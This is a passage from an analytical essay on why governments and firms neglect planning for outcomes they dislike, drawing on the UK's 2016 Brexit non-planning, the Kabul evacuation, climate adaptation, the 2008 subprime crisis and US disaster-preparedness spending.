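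There is little evidence for the model at the level of whole organisations. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking in a firm or a market. He relied on experiments with individuals, official inquiries such as the one into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and a few studies of professionals. In one of these studies, fund managers traded more after a year of beating the market but didn't trade less after a year of trailing it. Inquiries are a biased sample, since nobody investigates an organisation that ignored its warnings and suffered no harm.

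### What a plan gives away

An organisation may also see a bad outcome clearly and refuse to plan for it because of how the plan would look. People treat a forecast as a clue to what the forecaster wants. Stavrova (2019), in *Social Perception of Forecasters*, told 296 students in the Netherlands about an expert who predicted either that a new surveillance law would survive a referendum or that it wouldn't. On a nine-point scale, the students rated the expert's support for the law at 5.8 when the expert predicted it would survive and 3.6 when the expert predicted it wouldn't. They also guessed that the expert was more right-wing in the first case.

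In her second experiment, 198 people judged forecasters who did or did not expect each of 28 outcomes. The effect was strongest for outcomes that divide people, such as election results, and close to zero for some that nearly everyone wants or fears, such as the end of international terrorism or a rise in income inequality. In the third, 192 people read about Jack, a declared supporter of a political party. When he rated its chances as very slim instead of very good, readers thought he had less desire for it to win (7.2 against 8.0) and was less likely to vote for it (7.8 against 8.6). They still gave his stated loyalty a lot of weight.

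Stavrova tested forecasts, and a plan may be weaker evidence of what someone wants. People buy fire insurance without anyone suspecting them of wanting a fire. But if observers read plans as they read forecasts, officials should be most reluctant to prepare for lost votes, secessions and retreats, and comfortable preparing for earthquakes, which nobody suspects them of wanting. If officials simply avoided planning for whatever they disliked, they would neglect both kinds of event.

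Planning for an outcome can also change its probability. If depositors learn that a central bank is rehearsing their bank's failure, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. This is the best argument for refusing to plan, and the simple cost benchmark leaves it out by treating the probability *p* as fixed.

Suppose an outcome has a 40% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, and a cheap plan would cut that loss to 80. The plan lowers the expected loss from 40 to 32, and news of it would have to raise the outcome's probability to 50% to bring the expected loss back to 40. At any starting probability, a plan that cuts the loss by a fifth is worth having unless publicity makes the outcome more than 1.25 times as likely. If the plan has only a 50% chance of leaking, the leak would have to make the outcome more than 1.5 times as likely to outweigh the benefit.

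### Britain's 2016 referendum

In June 2016 the UK voted on whether to leave the European Union. David Cameron's government wanted to stay, and its official position was that it would do no contingency planning for a vote to leave, apart from Treasury work on financial stability. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017) compares this with the 1975 referendum, when the government also wanted to stay but the Cabinet Office ran a "fairly intensive" programme of planning for withdrawal. Officials worked on how long the talks would take, what leaving would cost, and what would happen to tariffs and payments to farmers.

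Opposition to leaving can't by itself explain why the government didn't plan for it in 2016, because the 1975 government also opposed leaving and planned for it anyway. The difference may be that the 1975 campaign to stay was comfortably ahead and won about two-thirds of the vote, so a plan for defeat would have done little to help the other side.

Twelve days after the 2016 EU referendum, MPs questioned Oliver Letwin, the minister responsible for preparing the ground for withdrawal. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016) records the exchange. Crispin Blunt, the committee's chair, asked why the national security strategy didn't mention leaving the EU. Letwin answered, "Because the Government's firm intent was to remain part of the EU." When Blunt pointed out that the government had handed the decision to the voters, Letwin replied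 that the government's strategy included remaining.

Letwin's answer is the clearest sign in this case that preference decided what went into the plan, because he cited ministers' wishes as the reason for leaving out a possible outcome. A joint committee of MPs and peers, whose report Civil Service World covered, concluded that the omission put political interests above national security.

#### The fear of leaks

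Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, told MPs that the government had discussed contingency planning for Brexit before the campaign and decided against it (Foster, 2016, *Lack of Whitehall Brexit planning "not an oversight"*). He argued that if evidence of the consequences had leaked, people would have seen it as "an unwarranted intervention" in the campaign. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK cabinet secretaries defend pre-vote Brexit planning* (2016), Cameron feared that a leak would let Leave campaigners argue that the government expected to lose.

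These two fears are hard to reconcile, because in Hammond's account a leaked plan would have looked like an attempt to frighten voters, and in Cameron's it would have looked like an admission of defeat. Hammond's account is also hard to reconcile with the government's public conduct, which shows that it wasn't very worried about accusations of scaremongering. The Treasury announced in a headline on its website that the economy would fall into recession if Britain left, and the government spent £9.3 million on a leaflet to every household in favour of staying.

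Cameron's fear of a leak deserves more respect, because a small swing can greatly change the odds in a close vote. Suppose Leave had a 40% chance of winning, and forecasts of its vote share were typically off by about three percentage points. A leak that moved one voter in a hundred from Remain to Leave would have raised its chance to about 53%. If planning would have cut the loss from a Leave win by a fifth, any chance above 50% would have outweighed that saving.

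It is doubtful that a leak would have moved that many people. One had already happened in May 2015, when the Bank of England accidentally emailed a newspaper the details of Project Bookend, its confidential study of the economic risks of leaving. Labour attacked the "secrecy and concealment", according to Channel 4 News' *Email blunder reveals secret Bank Brexit study* (2015). The Bank defended the work as one of its responsibilities and said that it "should not come as a surprise", according to DW's *Bank of England confirms Brexit research*. So the embarrassment was partly about the secrecy. But that leak came more than a year before the vote, from an institution that wasn't campaigning. A leak from Cameron's own office in the final month would probably have caused more trouble.

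Blunt, one of the government's critics, also told Hammond that officials prepare substantially for different general election results and that "None of that stuff ever leaks." Sir Simon McDonald, the Foreign Office's most senior official, replied that an election can bring in a completely different government, whereas this government would stay in place until 2020. That may justify running the two processes differently, but it doesn't affect whether officials can keep a secret.

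#### What the Bank and the Treasury did

The Treasury and the Bank openly prepared for the financial shock of a Leave vote. Letwin told the committee that the Chancellor and the Governor had made it clear they were planning for it, and that this work had stabilised markets. Nobody on the committee suggested that announcing the plans had helped Leave. If the mere existence of a plan were so damaging, this one should have done damage too.

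The Treasury's ministers were no keener to leave the EU than the rest of the government. They planned for the effects of a Leave vote that would come within hours and put off planning for those that would come over months. Short time horizons and fear of blame explain this better than dislike of the outcome does, since a market panic on the morning after the vote would have been their problem whoever was prime minister a few months later. Central banks also rehearse bad outcomes routinely, so people are somewhat used to hearing about their plans without taking them for predictions. Even so, when the Bank of England later published two scenarios for a disruptive or disorderly exit, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the Governor, Mark Carney, to explain the difference between a scenario and a forecast, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

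#### Letwin's defence

Letwin's main argument was about authority, not leaks. He argued that because Cameron had resigned, a new prime minister would decide how to negotiate, and no earlier plan could have bound them. But Cameron had promised throughout the campaign to stay on whatever the result, so this can't have been the reason for not planning at the time.

His description of his new job weakens the argument further. His unit was hiring a team, gathering facts such as which tariffs each industry might face, and writing papers on the options. It made no recommendations, so that the next prime minister would be free to choose. He called the work "totally necessary and abundantly worthwhile". None of it depended on who won the leadership, and officials could have started it in 2015.

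A better excuse is that nobody knew what leaving would mean. Sir Jeremy Heywood, the head of the civil service, told MPs that the Leave campaign had many strands and that officials might have done a lot of work on something irrelevant. This low-tractability explanation is partly right. By Heywood's account, very little of the roadmap Vote Leave published a week before the referendum had happened. But Britain would need trade negotiators under almost any version of leaving. The EU had handled the country's trade talks for decades, and Letwin couldn't yet say how many people he would need to bring in from outside. Mengesha and colleagues' advice to buy capabilities that help in many scenarios would have applied easily here.

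#### Working around the ban

The ban wasn't total, and officials found gaps in it. Parliament had required the government by law to publish reports on matters such as the alternatives to EU membership, and Heywood later called the background work "extremely valuable". In the last 28 days of the campaign, officials studied what Leave campaigners were saying. They also held an away day, without Cameron's knowledge, on the issues they would face the morning after a Leave vote. Heywood denied that this was contingency planning because "there was no plan". He told BBC News' *Brexit* that Cameron's "red line" was that officials mustn't talk to Leave campaigners or draw up elaborate plans.

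Heywood and his colleagues took a Leave vote seriously while the prime minister forbade them to plan for it. This doesn't look like Bénabou's hierarchy, where subordinates come to share the leader's delusion. They behaved more like people who knew Leave might win and feared how it would look to say so. The clearest support for the denial model is Letwin's remark about firm intent, but a politician defending a decision after the event isn't a reliable guide to what his colleagues believed before it.

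#### The verdict and the next refusal

In July 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee called the decision not to plan for a Leave vote "gross negligence", according to *Brexit* (Foster, 2016). The committee wrote that the decision had worsened uncertainty after the vote and made the new government's task substantially harder. Blunt had backed Leave, so he had a motive to blame Cameron, and the committee had no way to measure the harm. Letwin thought two months would be enough to catch up. Parliament didn't pass the law authorising notice of withdrawal until March 2017, so the government had more than eight months to do the planning it had skipped.

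The Public Administration committee found "no adequate reason" for the refusal and asked for civil servants to prepare for both results in any future referendum. The government rejected this request in the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee Report* (2017). Ministers wrote that the government of the day should decide how officials prepare, and that officials didn't need confidential talks with the campaigns beforehand because the government would continue whatever the outcome. In 2016 Letwin had defended the lack of a plan on the grounds that the prime minister had changed.

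By March 2017 there was a second unwanted outcome to plan for, leaving the EU without a deal. The Foreign Affairs Committee wrote that month that this possibility was "real enough to justify planning for it", that it had seen no evidence of serious preparation, and that repeating the earlier mistake would be "a serious dereliction of duty" (quoted in Regulation Tomorrow, 2017). The signalling explanation fits this case poorly. Theresa May's government was threatening to walk away from a bad deal, and visible preparations would have made the threat more believable. If ministers weren't preparing, they gave up a useful signal. They may have been preparing in secret, or have had no staff to spare, but dislike of the outcome is a more plausible explanation here than it was in 2016.

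### Kabul, 2021

In Afghanistan, officials had better grounds for fearing that a plan would bring about the outcome they wanted to avoid. Soldiers who expect their army to lose may stop fighting, and seeing Americans leave in a hurry could quickly convince them that it will. After the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, President Biden said that the Afghan government had discouraged a mass evacuation for fear of a "crisis of confidence". In April 2023 the White House said it had also avoided publicising the worst case, so as not to signal a lack of confidence in Afghan forces.

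That is a reason to keep a plan quiet, but it doesn't excuse failing to make one. The US State Department reviewed its own part in the evacuation and released some of the findings in June 2023. The reviewers found that senior officials had given too little thought to worst-case scenarios and how quickly they might arrive. The military had already been planning for an evacuation, but it was unclear who was leading the State Department's side of the work. The department could easily have put someone in charge without Afghan soldiers hearing about it.

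The department even had one of the protections that Bénabou recommends, a "dissent channel" through which diplomats can challenge policy without punishment. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, about two dozen embassy staff used it in mid-July, about a month before Kabul fell, to warn Washington that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Protected dissent can get bad news to the top, but a month before the collapse is very late to start planning a large evacuation.

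British MPs reached similar conclusions about their own government in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Missing in action* (2022), which described "systemic failures of intelligence, diplomacy, planning and preparation". The mention of intelligence complicates the case, because officials who honestly expected Kabul to hold out for months would have planned for a slower departure without refusing to consider a faster collapse. They may have expected this partly because they hoped for it, but the outcome alone can't show whether hope influenced their judgement.

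### A warmer climate

For years, many people who wanted to cut greenhouse gas emissions were reluctant to discuss adaptation, meaning sea walls, hardier crops and other ways of living with a warmer climate. They worried that planning for warming would look like accepting it and would take the pressure off governments to prevent it. Al Gore, in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". In 2007 Roger Pielke Jr. and colleagues published an article in *Nature* titled "Lifting the taboo on adaptation".

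These campaigners talked about warming constantly, so they were hardly in denial about it. Bénabou's model better fits people who kept investing in fossil fuels as if nothing was wrong. The campaigners' reluctance to discuss adaptation is a signalling problem, and a stronger one than Cameron's in one respect, because cutting emissions depends on many governments believing that the others haven't given up. But some further warming was already unavoidable by the 1990s, and planning for it couldn't make it more likely, so there was little case for refusing to prepare for it.

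By one measure, warming of 3°C or more is studied less than its likelihood would justify. In *Betting on the Best Case* (2021), Florian Jehn and colleagues counted how often the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, mention different levels of warming, and compared the counts with estimates of how likely each level was. Their 2022 follow-up found that the panel's attention had shifted towards lower temperatures over time.

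Wishful thinking is only one possible reason. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, and they asked the panel for a special report on 1.5°C. Scientists who answer governments' questions will mostly study the futures governments are aiming for, so the research can end up lopsided even if nobody believes the target is likely to be met. Letwin's security strategy had the same flaw, because it used a target in place of a range of possible outcomes.

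How often a report mentions a temperature is also a crude measure of how much anyone has studied it, let alone prepared for it. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers had relied too heavily on a pathway with very high emissions and had wrongly treated it as business as usual. Both complaints could be right, since one is about the warming that the panel discusses and the other is about the emissions that researchers put into their models. But researchers who avoided frightening futures would be unlikely to have made that pathway so popular.

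## Was wishful thinking behind the poor preparation for the 2008 financial crisis?

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated how much investors would lose on a pool of American mortgages under five scenarios for house prices. In the worst, which they called "meltdown", prices fell by 5% a year for three years. House prices then did slightly worse than that, and losses on similar loans matched or slightly exceeded the analysts' estimate. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008.

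The analysts recorded the probability of each scenario separately from the loss it would cause, so it is possible to check which one they got wrong.

The mortgages were subprime, which means the borrowers had poor credit records. Banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses. The top tranche, usually rated AAA, the best credit rating, loses money only after the tranches below it have nothing left.

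### What the analysts got right

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), split the growth of foreclosures into two parts:

d*f*/d*t* = d*f*/d*h* × d*h*/d*t*

Here *f* is foreclosures, *h* is house prices and *t* is time. The first part is how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices, and the second is how house prices change over time. Investors who lost money must have misjudged at least one of them.

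To test whether anyone could have estimated how foreclosures would respond to house prices, Gerardi and colleagues built standard default models using only data available at the start of 2005, then gave them the true path of prices. A model of Massachusetts homeowners, based on data from 2000 to 2004, when prices there only rose, accounted for about 85% of foreclosures by the end of 2007 among subprime buyers from 2004, and 63% among those from 2005. The economist Nicholas Souleles objected that these results depend on the shape of the curve the modellers chose, and that nobody in 2005 could have known which shape would work.

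The study also examined what five large banks had written between 2004 and 2006. Most analysts understood the link between house prices and losses very well. One bank's charts from April 2006 implied that a 20% fall in prices would leave 35% of loans in arrears and 4% of the money lost. The actual figures in 2008 were 39% and 4.27%. The exception was the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which predicted losses of only 5.8% from a severe fall in prices. Analysts at one of the banks complained that this was less than half their own estimate for the same scenario.

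*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reproduces Lehman's table, which had five rows. The last column below gives a gloomier set of probabilities for comparison.

| House prices | Loss on the loans | Lehman's probability | Gloomier probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 1.4% | 15% | 0% |
| Rise 8% a year | 3.2% | 15% | 0% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 5.6% | 50% | 50% |
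| Flat for three years, then 5% growth | 11.1% | 15% | 30% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then 5% growth | 17.1% | 5% | 20% |

Weighting each loss by the probability Lehman gave it produces an expected loss of 6.0%. The gloomier column moves the 30% that Lehman gave to the two boom scenarios onto the two bad ones, which raises the expected loss to about 9.6%, a large but not ruinous difference.

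The chance of a meltdown matters much more to holders of the middle tranches. Flat prices would have wiped out only the lowest-rated tranches, whereas a meltdown would have caused heavy losses on all but the highest-rated. Raising the chance of a meltdown from 5% to 20% therefore makes a heavy loss on a middle tranche four times as likely.

Banks then concentrated this risk by buying lower-rated tranches from many deals, pooling them and selling new tranches of the pool, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). When house prices fell across the country, the lower tranches failed together. Investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA mortgage securities created in 2006, but on about 90% of the AAA tranches of that year's CDOs. The banks that built the CDOs often kept the safest-looking tranches themselves. Whether that was prudent depended almost entirely on the probability in the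 bottom row of Lehman's table.

### Was 5% too low?

Lehman's 5% estimate for a steep fall in house prices is hard to call low on the price record alone. In December 2005, analysts at another bank wrote that American house prices had not fallen over any year since at least 1972, which is about eleven three-year periods in a row without a fall. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened in *n* tries, is 1/(*n* + 2), which here gives 1 in 13, or about 8%. That estimate covers a fall of any size, and a steep fall would be less likely.

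The level of house prices was a better guide to the risk than the fact that they had not fallen before. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages, and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini noticed that prices had risen 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7% a year over the next five years. Prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to the old trend. Paulson's bets against subprime mortgages made $15 billion. Lehman's optimism is clearer in the top rows of its table, where its analysts gave a 30% chance that prices would keep rising by at least 8% a year for the life of the loans.

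Once prices turned, analysts at JPMorgan repeatedly thought the fall was ending. Their report titles included the phrases "early stabilization signs" in December 2006, "continued stabilization" in March 2007 and "near bottom" that September. The November 2007 title began with "UGLY!" The analysts look a lot like the football fans who kept predicting too many wins for their favourite team, but forecasters with nothing at stake also tend to expect an unusual movement to end soon. By May 2008 the JPMorgan analysts expected prices to drop another 15%, so their optimism did not last once the evidence was unmistakable. Similarly, Engelmann and colleagues found that people deceived themselves less about the striped patterns when the patterns were easy to read.

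### What the managers did with their own money

A bank's published forecast may not reflect what its staff believe. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked for better evidence of those beliefs in the homes that staff bought for themselves. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, so buyers have a strong reason to get the decision right, whatever their bonuses reward.

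"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" took 400 names from the attendance list of the securitisation industry's main conference in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors who traded, priced or issued mortgage securities. The paper compared them with two groups. The first was 400 analysts who covered large listed companies other than housebuilders, worked at similar firms and also received bonuses in the boom. The second was 400 lawyers outside real estate, of similar age and from the same places. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

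If the securitisation managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006 or at least stopped buying more. In 2005 they bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, against 7.0 among the analysts and 8.2 among the lawyers. They were also less likely to sell a home without buying another, at 2.4 per 100 against 4.4 and 6.0. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for owning several homes, the difference in buying was statistically significant between managers and analysts but not between managers and lawyers. The cautious conclusion is that people at the centre of the mortgage business were no more careful than outsiders.

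The gap was wider where the bubble was bigger. In 2004–2005 it was about 22 purchases a year per 100 homeowners in Southern California and 5.5 in the New York area, although the Californian figure is based on only 52 people.

Cheng and colleagues tested other explanations for the managers' home purchases. The managers put down about the same share of the price as everyone else, so they weren't leaving the risk with their lenders, and they showed little sign of favouring states where a lender can't pursue a defaulter's other assets. Their incomes had jumped by about 37%, much more than the analysts', which could explain why they bought homes. But managers who expected their bonuses to stop should have bought homes that were modest relative to their current income, and there was little sign that they did. In 2007–2009 the managers also sold the homes they had bought in the boom faster than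 the other groups did, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to continue.

The study has no data on the rest of the managers' finances. Some may have bet against housebuilders' shares while buying a beach house, though hedging a home is difficult and expensive. The study also doesn't show why managers were optimistic. People who expect housing to do well may be more likely to take a job in mortgages. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013) also suggested that firms exposed to housing may prefer to hire optimists because they are cheaper to motivate.

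The best clue about motive is a comparison within the securitisation group. Measured against simply keeping whatever they had owned in 2000, managers who issued and sold the securities did about 6 percentage points worse with their own homes than managers who bought the securities for investors. Managers at firms whose shares did worst in the crisis also did worse than those at the firms that came through best. If sellers had been knowingly passing on bad loans, they should have done better than their customers. Sellers also had more to gain from a continuing boom, so wishful thinking would produce this pattern, which also fits Bénabou's model of denial spreading within a firm. But the comparison is between 161 sellers and 239 buyers, and sellers may have done worse because they had bigger bonuses to spend.

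### The case that bankers knew

In a comment published with the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, the finance professor Deborah Lucas doubted the value of reading bank reports. Analysts write these reports to help sell securities, and reporting a high probability of a housing crash would have amounted to advice not to buy. After the crash, banks also had reason to insist that nobody could have foreseen it, because admitting otherwise would have invited lawsuits.

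Lucas noted that by 2004 the extra interest investors demanded on risky corporate debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, while companies were issuing far more of it. Investors might have accepted low interest because they thought defaults were unlikely or because they had an unusual appetite for risk. Lucas thought appetite for risk was the better explanation because the amount of risky debt was growing so fast. Charles Schultze, another economist at the discussion, blamed pay. Someone who collects bonuses for four or five good years and misses one or two after a crash still profits from a strategy that ruins the firm.

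Court documents partly support this. Lawsuits turned up messages in which traders called the securities they handled garbage. Cheng and colleagues cite a parody of "Ice Ice Baby" that a trader wrote in 2005 about churning out CDOs "even if the housing bubble looms". A trader could call a loan garbage and still expect rising house prices to prevent losses, because a borrower who can't pay can sell the house at a profit. But the song refers to the bubble itself, which is hard to reconcile with sincere optimism.

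Foote and colleagues think the pattern of losses contradicts the claim that insiders cheated outsiders. If that claim were true, the outsiders should have lost the money. But by June 2008, Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Six of the ten biggest losers owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into the bank's two mortgage funds that collapsed in 2007, and Lehman's staff owned nearly a third of the firm.

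They also checked whether a popular reform would have helped: the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made lenders keep 5% of the risk on certain mortgages. On the $791 billion of subprime loans made in 2006 and 2007, 5% is about $40 billion, and losses of 35% on that would have come to $14 billion in total. Eight firms each lost more than that without any such rule, so having more at stake would not have changed their minds.

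Large losses do not rule out pay as a cause, however. Some executives had made a great deal of money in earlier years, and a trader can be careless with the firm's capital while risking little personally. Pay can also shape belief, since someone who earns a living from rising house prices has a reason not to examine the case that they will fall. If that happened, the bankers' optimism was sincere, but their bonuses caused it.

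### Did almost everyone believe it?

Many people who had no bonuses at stake made the same mistake. Homebuyers stretched their budgets to buy larger houses, and academic economists disagreed about whether prices were too high. Foote and colleagues compare the boom to the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s and admit that economists have no good theory of why such beliefs spread.

The International Monetary Fund, which monitors the economies of its member countries, also missed the crisis, though it earned nothing from mortgages. Its Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The office blamed a high degree of groupthink, a general belief that a major crisis in a large rich economy was unlikely, and weak incentives to voice contrary views. Raghuram Rajan, then the Fund's chief economist,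 had warned publicly in 2005 that financial innovation might be making the world riskier, but this had little effect on the Fund's work.

Groupthink in this sense can occur without wishful thinking. Economists with the same training can overlook the same risks in banks whether or not they want banks to be safe, and staff who keep quiet to protect their careers may see the danger clearly.

| Fact | Bankers wanted prices to rise, so they expected it | Bankers knew the risk and took it for the pay | Almost everyone expected prices to rise |
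|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman gave meltdown a 5% chance | Explains it | Explains it, if the report was a sales tool | Explains it |
| Securitisation managers bought more homes in 2005 | Explains it | Hard to explain | Explains it, with help from bonuses |
| Sellers of the securities did worse with their homes than buyers | Explains it | Hard to explain | Does not explain it |
| Banks kept risky CDO tranches and lost heavily | Explains it | Explains it only if staff expected to be paid first | Explains it |
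| A trader joked in 2005 about a looming bubble | Hard to explain | Explains it | Hard to explain |
| The IMF missed the crisis | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Explains it |

It is hard to tell whether the managers' wishes misled them or they simply made the same mistake as everyone else, because many of the people who shared the mistake also shared the wish. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 78% of the analysts and 89% of the lawyers owned a home at some point in the 2000s. They also stood to gain from rising prices, so they are a poor stand-in for people with no preference. A cleaner test would compare the managers with well-informed renters who were saving to buy and hoping that prices would fall. Paulson comes close to being a disinterested outsider, but he became famous because he was right, while outsiders who bet on a crash in 2002 got little attention.

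There is fairly good evidence that most mid-level managers believed in what they were selling, but much weaker evidence that they believed in it because they wanted to.

### An official scenario that went out of date

Foote and colleagues argue that if nobody can reliably spot a bubble, regulators should ask whether a firm would survive a crash, such as a 20% fall in house prices, rather than how likely a crash is. Bank regulators have run stress tests of this kind since 2009, but the United States already had one before the crisis for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that mattered most to the mortgage market.

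Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, private companies with a government charter, bought mortgages from lenders and guaranteed them. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to work out how much capital each would need to survive ten years of heavy defaults and large swings in interest rates. Congress specified that the defaults should match the worst any sizeable region of the country had experienced. OFHEO based them on loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, where a collapse in oil prices had wrecked the local economy. The test took effect in 2002.

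Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, re-examined the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two faults. OFHEO never changed the model or re-estimated its parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing quickly. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Either fault alone would have made the test seriously underestimate the companies' losses.

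The law required officials to plan for an outcome that the companies, Congress and the regulator all wanted to avoid, so they could hardly have refused to consider it. But they based that scenario on the worst regional slump on record, and the national slump turned out to be worse. Updating the test was also laborious because its model was part of a federal regulation. OFHEO could not revise it without a formal proposal and public comment, during which the companies could object to any change that raised their capital requirements.

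That explains a delay better than it explains six years without a change. Officials who had thought a national fall in house prices was likely could have started the process in 2003 or 2004, though few people would have seen the urgency during a boom. OFHEO still classed both companies as adequately capitalised a few months before the government took control of them in September 2008. By 2012 the Treasury had put $187.5 billion into them.

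## Why is little spent before natural disasters and much against terrorism?

Nobody in government wants a flood or a bombing, but American governments have spent little preparing for natural disasters and much on counterterrorism, so dislike of a scenario cannot by itself explain why governments neglect it. Natural disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year to property and crops between 1985 and 2004, and the federal government spent about $195 million a year preparing for them, according to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) estimates that federal, state and local governments raised their yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism by about $75 billion in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

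The two totals cover different things. The disaster total counts federal programmes such as flood control and firefighter training, while the terrorism total includes intelligence. But most state spending on disaster preparedness only matches federal grants, so adding it would barely narrow the gap of nearly 400 to one.

### What wins votes

Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters gave presidents a reason to prepare for disasters. For more than 3,000 counties, they combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, and with records of storms, floods, fires and earthquakes that caused at least $50,000 of damage. They then compared each county with itself over time, after removing the national swing in each election. Lasting differences between counties, such as frequent flooding or a habit of voting Republican,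 therefore can't explain the results.

Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending did not. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, and nationally each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Damage itself lost the party few votes, though the estimated loss roughly doubled for damage in the last year before an election. A flood followed by generous relief may therefore be a less unwanted scenario for a president than it looks.

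Healy and Malhotra tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness. Projects that began and ended within one term won no votes, even though voters might find it easier to credit a president for these than for a levee that takes ten years to build. Big projects, which voters may be more likely to notice, did no better. Who received the money did matter. Relief won votes when it went straight to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not when it paid for clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't test whether voters would reward a president for a grant to strengthen their own house.

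Over the same years, relief grew much faster than preparedness.

| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Relief per $1 of preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $3.50 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.02 | $7 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.22 | $31 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.75 | $20 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $3.55 | $19 |

The 2004 preparedness figure includes grants to fire departments that were mostly for terrorism. Without them it falls to $0.53, and relief was about 129 times as large. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) puts the ratio of relief to preparedness spending at about 30 to one for 1985 to 2010. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) puts it between two to one and fifteen to one. The estimates probably differ because researchers define preparedness differently and because one bad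 hurricane season can multiply relief spending. More recently, the federal government has cut both kinds of spending and left states and local governments to cover more of the cost, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

### What a dollar of preparedness saves

The ratio of relief to preparedness spending can be high even in a well-prepared country, which still needs relief after a hurricane. The better test of underpreparation is how much damage an extra dollar of preparedness prevents. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, controlling for earlier damage and relief. A 1% rise in preparedness spending was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage.

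That is a small percentage of a large sum. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, and 0.105% of that is about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, and 1% of that is $6.7 million. So each extra dollar prevented

49.4 / 6.7 ≈ $7.37

of damage within a single cycle. A levee goes on working after that. Healy and Malhotra assumed that it wears out by 6% a year and that the money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere. Over four years these compound to 26% and 17%, so each cycle's saving is worth 1/(1.26 × 1.17), or about 0.68, of the one before. The total over all future cycles is

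7.37 × (0.68 + 0.68² + 0.68³ + …)

which comes to a little over $15.

This figure is rough. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 alone gives a 95% range of about $3 to $27. The figure also leaves out lives saved, which would raise it. It describes a typical project, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next project to achieve less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent ones first. Other estimates are similar. Georgia Tech cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of $13, and 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives $4 to $15.

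Even if an extra dollar averted only $3 of damage, the federal government was underprepared by the cost-benefit benchmark, which calls for spending until the last dollar averts one dollar of damage. If the 0.105% held at any budget, which is a big assumption, spending would have to rise nearly twelvefold, to about $2.3 billion a year, to reach that point. That would still be less than the $3.05 billion a year the government spent on relief.

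### What voters say they want

Surveys suggest that voters do value disaster preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra concluded that they "seem interested only in the cure". Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to split $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. The federal government was giving it about 3%, spending 30 times as much on relief. Respondents who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparedness.

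One of their results is evidence against wishful thinking, at least among voters. People who thought a disaster was likely to hit their county didn't want to give preparedness a larger share than anyone else did, and neither did people who had lived through a disaster. If optimism were reducing support, people who expected a disaster should have wanted to spend more on preparedness. Patient people did want to spend more, which fits better with the explanation that voters have short time horizons.

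Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and partly repeated the survey with 2,104 people in 2023. When asked whether disaster prevention or relief should come first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Support for prevention held up after respondents read opposing arguments. Without prompting, 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief.

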